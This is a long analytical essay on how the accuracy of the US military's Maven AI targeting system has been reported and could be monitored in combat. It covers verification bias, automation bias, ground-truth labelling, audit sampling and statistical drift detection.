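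In 2021–22 the project also cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. The review of Manson's book gives no criterion for the choice. If the team chose by test score, accuracy could have appeared to drop in the field for reasons unrelated to snow. Suppose all 1,500 had a true accuracy of 60% and testers scored each on 100 images, with errors independent across algorithms. By luck alone, the best would score about 76%, and the top two dozen would average about 72%. In the field they would average about 60%, so anyone monitoring them would record a loss of 12 points although neither the models nor the conditions had changed. Real algorithms differ in quality, so testing would have removed some bad ones, but the team would need a new set of images to measure the accuracy of those it kept.

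*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Because this rate is per unit of area, it cannot be converted into precision without knowing how many real targets there were. Suppose the model correctly detects 160 vehicles spread over 100 square kilometres. At that rate it also raises 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 14%. If it instead assesses a single square kilometre and correctly detects 160 vehicles there, it raises only ten false alarms, and its precision is 94%.

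### The 90-day cycle of the 18th Airborne Corps

The corps had been testing the Maven Smart System since 2020 in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. These took soldiers through the whole process of finding, choosing and striking targets, and ended with live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the corps made improving the system routine. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one of the exercises.

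Development, testing, feedback and release followed a 90-day cycle, which the corps matched to its exercises. Users therefore tried each new version in a simulated operation soon after it was completed and quickly learned whether it worked. Several companies sometimes supplied competing algorithms for the same task, and ECS Federal, the contractor that integrated the system, could add or drop suppliers. A separate firm, MORSE Corporation, was responsible for continuous testing and evaluation. That separation is useful because a developer has an interest in its own algorithm's score, but Probasco's study contains none of MORSE's results.

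In at least one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm still worked but had become worse as the weather changed. They consulted the developers, who improved it across different weather conditions. This is the clearest public example of Maven's users detecting performance drift and getting it corrected. Probasco does not report how much performance was lost or recovered, or how long the repair took. The corps could evidently act faster than its 90-day schedule, which matters because a cycle that begins with the first snow in December does not end until March.

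Operators also disabled algorithms when they noticed a loss of accuracy. Probasco counts this as justified scepticism, unlike the early hostility of soldiers who simply thought the software didn't work. Switching off a failing model protects the mission immediately, before anyone has diagnosed the failure.

Turning an algorithm off when it performs poorly makes it harder to monitor, however. Suppose an algorithm has a precision of 75% in clear weather and 40% in snow, and crews turn it off whenever it snows. The log will then cover only clear days, so it will show a steady 75% and contain no snow detections for the developers to learn from. Running the model in the background, with its output hidden from the crew, would avoid this. Probasco does not say whether the corps did so.

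In 2024, Bloomberg reported results from tests with the corps. Maven identified about 60% of objects and the corps's human analysts identified 84%, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The summary adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate fell in other environments.

The comparison with people is the most valuable part because, as Manson told The Wire China, Maven's team struggled to test accuracy partly for lack of a human baseline. The result contradicts one key team member, whom Kraus quotes as saying that "the machine can't be worse than a human". But the summary omits how many images the test used, how long the analysts had for each, and whether the analysts and the model saw the same ones. Maven's defenders told Manson that such comparisons are unfair because an algorithm can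 search far more territory than any person and pass on what it finds for someone to verify. An analyst who spends a minute on each image may well be more accurate than a model that spends a fraction of a second, yet find fewer targets in a day.

### Why the figures form no trend

Read in order of date, the published numbers might suggest that Maven started well, collapsed, and then recovered to where it began.

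| Date | Place | Sensor | What was counted | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017, after a few days | Middle East or Africa (accounts differ) | ScanEagle drone video | Objects identified "correctly" | About 60% | Government Executive |
| December 2017, after just over a week | Same | ScanEagle drone video | Objects identified "correctly" | About 80% | Government Executive |
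| Early use, exact date not given | Somalia | Drone video | Detections that were wrong | More than half | Kraus |
| Not given | Afghanistan | Not given | "Success rate" | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Not given | Philippines | Not given | "Success rate" or "accuracy" | 30% or lower | *Point, click, destroy*; The Wire China |
| 2022, before retraining | Ukraine | Not given; satellite images used in retraining | "Detection scores" | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
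| "Long after" deployment | Ukraine | Not given | Wrong detections per square kilometre | 10 | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Reported in 2024 | Tests with the 18th Airborne Corps | Not given | Objects identified | About 60% (analysts 84%) | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |

The third column alone would prevent a comparison over time. A car in video from a small drone may fill hundreds of pixels and stay in view for several seconds. In a satellite image it may be a dozen pixels long and appear once, so a score of 60% on satellite images could be a greater achievement than 80% on drone video.

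The wording in the fourth column is no more precise. None of the sources defines "correctly", "success rate" or "detection scores", and the same model can produce very different percentages depending on the definition. In the example with 50 objects, 40 correct detections and 60 false ones, recall is 80%, precision is 40%, and the F1 score is 53%. "Identified" could also mean, in order of increasing difficulty, that the software noticed something was there, called the object a vehicle, or correctly called it a tank.

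The reported percentages also come without a number of objects or a confidence threshold. Measuring a real trend would require one definition of accuracy, one threshold and a fixed set of labelled images on which every version of the model is run, along with a fresh sample from each new theatre. Testing on both would help separate changes in the model from changes in the world. The Maven team or its contractors may well have such a series. The public has only officials' descriptions of progress and the recollections of a reporter's sources about moments that worried them, and these accounts concern different occasions.

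Comparisons within one source are safer than comparisons across the table. A single book reports the drop from Afghanistan to the Philippines, using the same terms for both, and the drop has a plausible physical cause. The low scores at the start of the war in Ukraine and Shanahan's explanation from 2017 fit the same pattern. Together, these reports make a good case that Maven's models lost a great deal of accuracy in new surroundings and regained some of it through local retraining. A commander could not use them to predict how much accuracy a current model would lose when next moved to a new area.

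### Use and accuracy in 2026

Far more is public about how much the US military uses Maven than about how well it works. James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said on 22 September 2026 that the Maven Smart System had gone from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports both statements but gives no accuracy figure.

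The number of targets the US can hit in a day does not measure Maven's accuracy, because a false alarm that passes every check also adds to the count. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised that number from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had raised it to 5,000. Language models do not find the objects in the images. Manson says they speed up the steps that lead to a decision. The fivefold increase is therefore no evidence that recognition improved.

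The most recent comments on recognition concern ships. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels. By the summer of 2025 the resulting algorithms could recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, though a demonstration doesn't show how often a model succeeds. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still not where anyone would want it to be, despite the enormous amount of data. On drone boats with one camera, sea spray on the lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship. A second camera might fix that, but more pictures of destroyers would not. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when the Maven team tried to build an algorithm to hunt submarines, it found that P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after each mission.

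Current models may be much better than those in the table, since developers have had years of combat imagery to learn from and image recognition in general has advanced. But the public cannot confirm this improvement from the numbers officials have chosen to release.

### The defence that people check every detection

The military responds to doubts about Maven's accuracy by saying that commanders always make the final decision, according to GZERO Media (2026). On this view, the software only has to draw attention to the right places, because people will discard its mistakes. *Point, click, destroy* gives an example that supports this argument. A drone strike was about to begin when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him, but when the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second, so even a tool with many false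 alarms could have saved his life.

Human checking works against false alarms, but it does little about missed targets when people look only at what the software has marked. In 2017, analysts watched the whole video with Maven's boxes laid over it, so they could still notice what it missed. Someone who searches thousands of square kilometres of satellite images by looking only at Maven's detections can't notice missed targets, so even careful checking can't raise a recall of 60%.

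The workload also grows with the area searched. On its busiest day, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 potential targets to Ukraine. At ten wrong detections per square kilometre, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would have produced 10,000 false alarms. Twenty people spending five seconds on each would clear them in about 42 minutes. For 100,000 square kilometres, about a sixth of Ukraine, the same team would need 69 hours without a break. Units can reduce the work by raising the threshold or searching only likely places, but both lead to more missed targets.

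An accuracy estimate based on users' clicks also depends on how carefully they check. One officer described his work to Manson as rapidly agreeing with the algorithm, "Accept. Accept. Accept." He might have been careless, or the software might have been right each time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which West Point cadets and members of the public identified aircraft with advice from an AI. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. Identifying aircraft from a printed guide is not targeting, and cadets are not experienced analysts, but the result suggests that users' clicks could also understate a model's accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 detections are correct. If users accepted everything, the model's precision would appear to be 100%. If they rejected every wrong detection and 45% of the right ones, they would accept 33, and its precision would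 appear to be 33%.

Human checks have also narrowed. Manson told Hendrix that the Maven Smart System's developers counted six points in their decision cycle that involved a person. In her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which supervision might satisfy. Manson pointed out that it does not promise a human in the loop, although military leaders often claim it does.

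She thinks the assurance that a human will always decide is not enough to judge the system by. She wants the military to disclose how long people take over each decision and how many sources they use to vet each target. Only an average can be calculated from the public figures, about 342 strikes a day over the 38 days against Iran. Depending on how many people shared the work, they could have spent hours reviewing each target or almost no time.

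## Where do correct answers come from in combat?

Calculating a model's precision or recall requires knowing what was really in the images, which engineers call ground truth. Developers get it by paying people to label images, but a unit at war has no labels for the images its model has just processed. It has to collect them from operators, other sensors, damage reports, intelligence and exercises, none of which exists mainly to evaluate software. The public evidence on how reliable such labels are comes mostly from civilian imagery and medicine, plus an experiment with military cadets and an account of damage assessment from 2005. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

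### Five sources of ground truth

The delays below are rough orders of magnitude, not measurements.

| Source | Delay | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator corrections | Seconds to minutes | Operators' attention | Cover little beyond what the model flagged; operators may defer to the model |
| Second look by another sensor | Minutes to days | Flight or satellite time | The second sensor makes its own errors; the object may have moved |
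| Battle damage assessment | Hours to weeks | Sensors and trained analysts | Covers only what was struck; pressure to report success |
| Later intelligence | Days to years | Collection, and matching reports to images | Favours important objects and captured ground |
| Instrumented exercises | Hours, but only while an exercise is on | Vehicles, crews and range time | Friendly vehicles on familiar terrain |

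Operators supply the fastest answers because they have to look at the detections anyway. Maven's analysts, for example, sent errors back for retraining. Judging 200 detections in a shift takes 17 minutes at five seconds each. Taking another 20 seconds to record a reason for each one brings the total to 83 minutes, so operators will be tempted to skip the reasons. Without a reason, a rejection doesn't always mean the detection was wrong. An operator hunting missile launchers may dismiss a correctly detected truck because nobody asked for trucks, and the record then counts the detection as an error.

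A second sensor adds information missing from the first image, but it can be wrong too. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) compared the damage labels people gave 15,814 buildings from drone images with those given from satellite images after three American hurricanes. The labels disagreed for 29.02% of the buildings, although both sets used the same damage scale and the images were taken within days of each other. The satellite labels under-reported damage by at least 20.43% compared with the drone labels.

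The drone images were much sharper than the satellite images, with pixels of 2 to 5 centimetres against 30 to 80. Manzini and colleagues still warn against treating the drone labels as the truth, because flood damage may be invisible from above, in which case both labels could be wrong. The disagreement matters for monitoring even if nobody can resolve it, because a model that reproduced the drone labels perfectly would score only 71% against the satellite labels. If a unit checked its model against drone labels in May and satellite labels in June, it could record a large fall in accuracy caused entirely by the change in image source.

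Buildings also stay in place, whereas a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour travels 15 kilometres in half an hour. An empty field on the second pass therefore does not prove that the first detection was false. If analysts leave such cases out, the record will overrepresent objects that stayed in place, including parked vehicles, wrecks and decoys.

Battle damage assessment is the military's check on what a strike achieved, and it can reveal what the target was, for example whether the wreckage is a burnt-out tank or a plywood decoy. The process has a poor record. Diehl and Sloan (2005), in *Battle Damage Assessment*, quote the Pentagon's verdict after the 1991 Gulf War that it was "slow and inadequate", and write that the pace of operations overwhelmed it again in Afghanistan and Iraq. In exercises in South Korea, their team saw delays of up to four hours in posting assessments, and incompatible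 message formats once created a 24-hour backlog. Analysts relied almost exclusively on imagery, although the exercise simulation could supply reports from more than 50 other collection assets.

Sensors have improved greatly since then, but in March 2026 The Washington Times (2026) quoted Brian O'Neill, who teaches intelligence at Georgia Tech, as writing that the limits of post-strike analysis "remain stubbornly familiar". By then, US forces had struck more than 9,000 targets in Iran. At half an hour per target, ten analysts working 12 hours a day would need over five weeks to assess them all.

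Damage assessment also needs the aircraft and satellites that search for new targets. Diehl and Sloan describe constant competition between the two tasks, and a trend among commanders to accept damage predicted by computer models instead of waiting for a report. A prediction may be good enough for deciding whether to strike again, but it is useless as ground truth for a recognition model because it assumes that the targeting staff identified the target correctly. Political pressure can also distort the reports. According to Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?*, President Trump declared within hours of the June 2025 strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites that they had "obliterated" the country's nuclear programme, without a formal assessment to support the claim.

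Later intelligence, such as a captured vehicle or a report from troops who reach the site, can settle questions that images cannot. But it can take years to reach the right people, if it reaches them at all, as the analyst's remark about the school in Minab showed.

Somebody also has to match each report to an image. Manzini and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared a model's damage labels with inspectors' reports from the ground. The researchers could match only 830 of 909 reports to a known building, even though they accepted any building within 20 metres. The model's average precision, a score that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, was 0.81 or 0.86 depending on how they converted the inspectors' categories into "damaged" and "undamaged". A team that changed its conversion rule between two monitoring reports could make a five-point drift appear or hide a real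 one.

Intelligence covers some places better than others. An advancing army can inspect the positions it captures but not the ones that stopped it, where the model may have performed worst.

Exercises can supply the correct answer for every frame. If every vehicle on a range carries a satellite-navigation recorder, software can compare the model's detections with the logged positions and count both misses and false alarms. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) recommends closing the gap between operational testing and training, because much of what the Pentagon learns about a system's performance emerges after formal testing. But the vehicles on the range are friendly forces' vehicles or mock-ups, and their camouflage copies only what the exercise staff knew about. A model could keep finding 80% of vehicles on the range for months after a new kind of netting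 had cut the share it finds at the front to 40%.

### Why checking detections can hide a collapse in recall

Suppose a unit reviews 10,000 frames, of which 500 show a vehicle. At first the model flags 500 frames, 400 of them correctly. Then the enemy changes its camouflage netting, and the model flags 250 frames, 200 of them correctly.

| | Old netting | New netting |
|---|---|---|
| Frames that hold a vehicle | 500 | 500 |
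| Frames flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 200 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| Vehicle frames among those not flagged | 100 of 9,500 | 300 of 9,750 |
| Expected misses in an audit of 1,000 unflagged frames | About 10 | About 31 |

People who check only the flagged frames find that four out of five detections are right, both before and after the change. They see no decline, although the model now misses three vehicles out of five instead of one. This is verification bias, which arises when a test's result determines which cases anyone verifies. The term comes from medicine, where a screening test can look better than it is if doctors follow up only the patients who test positive. Recall is especially vulnerable, because a unit that counts only the vehicles it confirmed in flagged frames will record a recall of 100% under both kinds of netting.

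The example is tidier than most real cases because precision stays the same only if false alarms halve along with correct detections, perhaps because the unit also moved away from a rocky area that used to confuse the model. If false alarms had stayed at 100, precision would have dropped to 67%, and the checkers would have noticed something but still underestimated the loss. The number of flagged frames does halve, but a commander could think the enemy had withdrawn.

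More sensors or better intelligence will not remove verification bias if staff use them only to follow up detections, because the missing information is in the frames that nobody had a reason to review. Battle damage assessment is even more selective, since a vehicle enters the record only if the model flagged it, an analyst accepted it and a commander chose to strike it.

### How many labels a unit needs

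Scarce labels delay even the discovery of a fall in precision, the easier of the two measures to check. Let p₀ be the accepted precision and p₁ the lower value that the unit wants to be able to detect. The number of independently checked detections it needs is approximately

n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The constant z_α sets the risk of a false alarm, and z_β sets the chance of catching a real fall. For a false-alarm risk of 5% and a 90% chance of detection, they are 1.645 and 1.282. If precision falls from 85% to 70%, the formula gives 62 as the number of labels needed to detect the fall. Collecting them at five a week takes about 12 weeks, during which the model gives twice as many false detections as its users expect. If each label also takes three weeks to arrive, the unit will know about the fall after about 15 weeks.

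Checking earlier doesn't help much. After four weeks the unit has 20 labels, and to keep the false-alarm risk below 5%, it can raise an alarm only if the model was right in 13 or fewer of those cases. A model whose precision has fallen to 70% would trigger that alarm only about 39% of the time, so the unit would probably miss the decline.

Large drops are much easier to detect. A fall from 70% to 30%, the size of the drop reported for Maven between Afghanistan and the Philippines, can be detected with about a dozen labels, assuming the figures refer to precision. A unit that gets five labels a week will have the most trouble with a moderate decline, because performance may change again before the unit has enough labels to detect it. Tracking two aircraft types separately would double the wait for each.

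### When the people who check are wrong

The calculation above assumes that the labels are right. If a is the share of wrong detections that operators accept and r the share of correct ones they reject, the precision they measure is

m = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

where p is the true precision. A real fall in p therefore appears in the record multiplied by (1 − a − r). Suppose operators accept half of all wrong detections and reject none of the correct ones. A fall from 85% to 70% then looks like a fall from 92.5% to 85%. The record looks healthy throughout, and it takes 142 labels instead of 62 to detect the change.

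Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The West Point experiment described earlier, in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also measured this bias in 236 cadets and 702 young members of the public with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge a partly hidden aircraft. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the answer against a guide, members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials.

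The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. The exact rates are unclear because the paper's tables give 14% and 23% while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. The cadets had also done much better during practice, with 77% correct against 52%, so they had less reason to defer. The public survey dates from 2022 and the cadet survey from 2025. Because of these differences, the comparison can't isolate the effect of military training.

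Claims about testing affected the cadets more than whether the adviser was an AI or a person, which made almost no difference. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. That is sensible if the claim is true, but a fielded model has by definition passed its tests, and its users will keep trusting that result after conditions change. *What is Human in Judgment?* also cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The corrections may therefore be least reliable when a model begins to fail after a long period of success.

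Operators can also reject correct answers, which raises r. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian airliner. A log of operator corrections would have recorded the system's answer as an error.

Trained people also disagree when no machine is advising them. In *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2021), seven specialists sorted images of bowel polyps into two categories. Pairs of specialists agreed on 72.9% of the images on average, and the vote was four to three on about one image in six. Two reviewers who each make independent errors 16% of the time would agree at about the same rate. A perfect model scored against one such reviewer would appear 84% accurate.

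Errors like these weaken monitoring even if they favour neither side. With a and r both at 15%, a fall in precision from 85% to 70% appears as a fall from 74.5% to 64%, and detecting it takes 161 labels.

High agreement can be misleading when targets are rare. Suppose two analysts review 10,000 frames and each marks 500 as holding a vehicle, but only 300 of those frames are the same. They disagree about 400 frames, so they agree on 96%. Of the 700 frames that at least one of them marked, they agree on only 43%. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement D_e expected by chance:

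α = 1 − D_o / D_e

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the observed disagreement (D_o) is 4% and the disagreement expected by chance (D_e) is 9.5%, so alpha is 0.58. *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful AI-generated images, reports nearly the same figures, with 96.0% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.562.

In that study, a third person settled the disputed images and labelled 66.2% of them hateful, although the agreement figures imply that only about 5% of all labels were "hateful". Hateful images were heavily concentrated among the disputed ones. If the same holds for camouflaged vehicles, a unit that discards every frame its analysts disagree about will lose many of the frames that contain real targets, including those that would have shown the model failing.

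Agreement also depends on what people are asked to mark. In *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013), thirteen annotators all agreed on only about 0.7% of the pixels that any of them had marked as fissures. Disagreement tends to occur along an object's edges, and a fissure is almost all edge. Small vehicles have a milder version of this problem. Testers commonly accept a detection if the model's box and the human's box overlap by at least half of their combined area. For a tank measuring 23 by 12 pixels in a satellite image, a human box shifted three pixels along both the tank's length and width reduces the overlap to 48%, so a perfect detection counts as an error. The same shift in a drone image, where the tank measures 70 by 36 pixels, leaves an overlap of 78%.

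### What counts as correct for a language model?

The large language models in the Maven Smart System produce summaries, answers and recommendations instead of bounding boxes. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook explains how supervised models learn from ground-truth labels, but leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions. Testing generative AI is difficult partly because "correct" has several meanings for a piece of text.

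If a summary of 30 reports about a river crossing includes the claim that twelve vehicles crossed on Tuesday, a reader can check it against the original report. The summary may also leave out a report that the bridge was mined. Finding that omission, like finding a missed tank, means going back through the source material. Here somebody has to read all 30 reports, which is the work the summary was meant to save. If the summary also includes a judgment that the enemy is probably preparing to withdraw, the answer may not be known for weeks. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence, since an event with a 70% probability fails to happen three times in ten. A recommendation to attack at night is even harder to grade, because nobody will see how a daytime attack would have gone.

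The score also depends on whether the team counts correct claims or error-free summaries. If each summary contains ten claims and each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, only about 60% of summaries will be free of errors. A monitoring team that switched from the first measure to the second would seem to have found a large decline, even though the model had not changed.

Sometimes the facts themselves are in dispute. If a model had summarised the strikes of June 2025 the next morning and written that they had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme, its claim would have matched the president's statement but gone beyond any formal assessment. One reviewer might mark the claim correct and another mark it unsupported because they are applying different rules, and a third opinion would not show which rule the unit wants. The monitoring programme has to choose the rule in advance,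 for example by requiring that every claim match a cited report and that the text name who made any contested claim.

Operators' reactions are weaker evidence for text summaries than for images. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false output, and a busy officer may find a summary clear and useful without checking whether it is accurate. Reviewers may also become stricter or more lenient over the months. A unit can test for this by having them re-rate the same 50 old summaries at regular intervals, without telling them that the summaries are old. If those ratings fall, the reviewers have become stricter, and an equal fall in the ratings of new summaries is not evidence that the model has got worse.

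### Audit samples, blind review and planted cases

The direct remedy for verification bias is an audit sample, a random selection of cases, including those the model did not flag, that people check by hand. In the netting example, an audit of 1,000 unflagged frames finds about 10 missed vehicles before the change and about 31 after. Chance would typically put the first number between 4 and 17 and the second between 20 and 42, so the two are easy to tell apart. Scaling these ranges up to all the unflagged frames gives a recall of 71% to 91% under the old netting and 33% to 51% under the new. At ten seconds a frame, each audit takes just under three hours. An audit of 100 frames would find about one miss before and three after, too few to reliably show a change.

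Audits must be much larger when targets are rare. If vehicles appeared in 5 frames out of 10,000 instead of 500, an audit would have to be a hundred times larger to find the same number of misses. People who label aerial photographs face the same problem. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) tested it by giving annotators two areas with the same number of targets, one covering 0.15 square kilometres and the other 4, or about 27 times as much ground to search.

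A unit can save effort by checking some groups of frames more heavily than others, as long as it checks some frames from every group. *BD-SAT* (2024), a set of land-cover maps for the area around Dhaka, used two groups of annotators and a panel of experts. The experts labelled all of the area where the two groups disagreed but only 10% of the area where they agreed. In that 10% sample, the experts confirmed more than 99% of the agreed labels in every class except urban structures, where they confirmed 98.6%. Without the sample, the project would have had no evidence for its assumption that the agreed labels were accurate.

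A military version might review every frame in which the model's confidence was just below the threshold, and 2% of the rest. When calculating recall, the team then has to count each miss found in the 2% sample as 50, or the heavily checked frames would dominate the result. The audit also supplies empty frames that a person has verified, which are useful because, as Pierson points out, negative examples often matter as much as positive detections in training data.

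Blind second review guards against automation bias. A second analyst labels the raw image without seeing the model's box, its confidence score or the first analyst's verdict. The West Point experiment suggests a variant that needs no second analyst, in which the operator records an answer before seeing the model's for a sample of cases. This also shows how often the model's advice changes operators' minds, and in which direction. Neither method can add information that the image lacks. If the netting hides a vehicle completely, two independent analysts will both call the frame empty, and only another sensor or a report from the ground can correct them.

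Comparing models has a similar limit. Engineers sometimes run different models on the same input and investigate disagreements, which helps them decide what scarce reviewers should check. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that this finds a fault only if at least one model gives a different answer. For example, models trained on the same summer pictures may all miss the same tank in snow.

When analysts disagree, a third can decide, as in *AnimalFarm*, but the result is still a considered opinion. Even the "gold standard" in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* was one expert's annotation that another annotator had reviewed. The record should keep each analyst's vote, because a frame that split the analysts is a different kind of evidence about the model from one on which they all agreed.

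Planted test cases measure the checkers. The unit inserts detections with known answers into the review queue and counts how many wrong ones the operators accept and how many correct ones they reject. These are the quantities a and r, and with them the unit can recover an estimate of the true precision:

p = (m − a) / (1 − a − r)

Suppose operators accept 80% of all detections, and the planted cases show that they accept 40% of wrong detections and reject 5% of correct ones. The true precision is then about 73%. This estimate needs many planted cases. If the 40% comes from 8 acceptances out of 20 planted errors, the true acceptance rate for wrong detections could plausibly be between 19% and 64%, which would put the true precision between 52% and 80%. With 200 planted errors, the range for precision narrows to about 69% to 76%.

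Operators must not be able to recognise the planted cases, or they will review those more carefully than the rest. Nobody must be able to act on a false target either, so the safest place for planted cases is a queue of recorded footage with no connection to live strikes. Planting old labelled images in the model's own input will show whether a software update or a faulty installation has changed the model's answers. But those images show last year's vehicles, so a model that still recognises all of them may be missing newer ones.

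## Can a loss of accuracy be detected before the correct answers arrive?

An online shop learns within minutes whether customers like its recommendations, because they click on them or ignore them. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), a lecture text, calls the delay between a prediction and its feedback the feedback loop length. For a military unit, this delay can be months. The unit in the earlier example had five labels a week and needed about 15 weeks to notice a fall in precision. But its aircraft may take thousands of images a day, and software can compare them with older images immediately. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* that engineers use changes in the data as a proxy for performance when correct answers are unavailable.

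Such comparisons can show within a day that the images or the model's outputs have changed, but using them to estimate how much accuracy the model has lost requires an assumption about the kind of shift. The measured results below come from civilian benchmarks, and the figures for vehicles and aircraft are invented.

### Comparing a new batch with the reference data

The simplest methods take one number from each image, such as its contrast, and compare its distribution in a new batch with its distribution in the reference data, for example the images used in acceptance testing. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

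D = max_z |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

F(z) is the share of images with a value of z or less. If 40% of the reference images have a contrast of 0.3 or less, against 55% of today's, and the gap is no larger anywhere else, D is 0.15. With n reference images and m new ones, a test at the 1% level raises an alarm when D exceeds about

1.63 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

At that level, 1% of batches would set off an alarm even if nothing had changed. With 1,000 images on each side the limit is 0.073, so a gap of 0.15 raises an alarm. With 100 on each side the limit is 0.23, and the same gap does not. With 100,000 on each side the limit is 0.007, so a difference of less than one percentage point can raise an alarm, although it would hardly affect a tank detector. An alarm is evidence that something changed, but with a large batch the change may be too small to matter.

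The population stability index measures the size of the change instead. Engineers divide the values into bins and calculate

PSI = Σ_i (q_i − p_i) × ln(q_i / p_i)

where p_i is the share of reference images in bin i and q_i the share of new ones. If dark, medium and bright images go from 30%, 40% and 30% of the total to 10%, 40% and 50%, the index is 0.32. Domo's *Machine Learning Model Monitoring*, a software vendor's guide, gives 0.2 as the level above which a shift typically needs investigation. That rule of thumb ignores the size of the batch. With ten bins and only 50 new images, chance alone produces an average index of nearly 0.2.

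Tests on one number at a time can miss a change in how the numbers combine. Suppose half the reference images show pale vehicles on dark ground and the other half show dark vehicles on pale ground. The enemy then repaints every vehicle to match the ground it stands on. Vehicle brightness and ground brightness each have the same distribution as before, so testing them separately would not detect the change.

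Maximum mean discrepancy can detect this because it compares whole images, or lists of features that describe them:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

The software compares new images with reference images using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. It adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If reference images have an average similarity of 0.60 to each other, new images 0.64 to each other, and the two groups 0.45 across, the result is 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.34. If nothing has changed, the result is close to zero. To set the alarm limit, the software mixes the two groups, splits them at random many times and recalculates the result each time. It raises an alarm if the real value is higher than 99% of the shuffled ones.

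Raw pixels are a poor basis for this comparison because an image may have millions of them, and most show empty ground. Engineers first reduce each image to a short list of features. DataEval suggests using principal component analysis, untrained autoencoders (networks that compress images using random weights) or the output of the deployed model. The choice of features determines what the test can detect. Features that summarise a whole image, such as average brightness, will probably not reveal new nets on tanks.

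The model's own uncertainty is another possible signal. DataEval's tutorial *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty* demonstrates this with the object detector YOLOv8. It converts each detection into an uncertainty value, then compares the values for everyday photographs and maritime drone images, overall and for each class. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other. These two sets of images differ far more than images of the same front from two different weeks, so the demonstration does not show how well the method detects mild shifts. The signal also disappears when a model is wrong but confident, as the Air Force's experimental program was.

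### Why normal operations set off alarms

All these tests assume that, if nothing is wrong, a new batch resembles a random sample of the reference data, but operational batches rarely do. If the reference data are half day and half night, every batch from a night flight will look abnormal. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) proposes testing for differences conditional on a context that is allowed to change. Images from a night flight would then be compared only with reference images taken at night.

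If a unit tells the software to treat snow as normal, the software will stop raising alarms about snow, including kinds of snow the model has never handled well. The unit should treat a condition as normal only if testers have already measured acceptable performance in it.

A single monitor for the whole unit would also miss some failures. Leest and colleagues point out that failures often occur in a small part of the data and don't show up in overall figures. Monitoring each aircraft separately helps, but it multiplies the number of tests. Tracking five measures on each of ten aircraft takes 50 monitors. If the unit tests each one daily at the 1% level, it should expect 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 false alarms a day, or about one every two days. Testing at the 0.02% level reduces that to one every 100 days, but real failures then take much longer to detect.

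Running alarms reduce this cost by accumulating small deviations over many days. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The sum S_t starts at zero. The value z_t is how far the measure on day t lies from its baseline in the worrying direction, measured in standard deviations of its normal daily variation. The allowance k, often half the shift that the unit wants to detect, keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum. The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a limit h. With k at 0.5, five days with deviations of 1.2, 0.4, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.1 raise the sum to 2.6, although none of those days is unusual by itself.

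The table compares the two approaches for 50 monitors, with limits set so that both give one false alarm about every 100 days. For the CUSUM, the limit h is 6.7.

| Lasting shift in one measure | Average wait with separate daily tests | Average wait with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | About 180 days | About 14 days |
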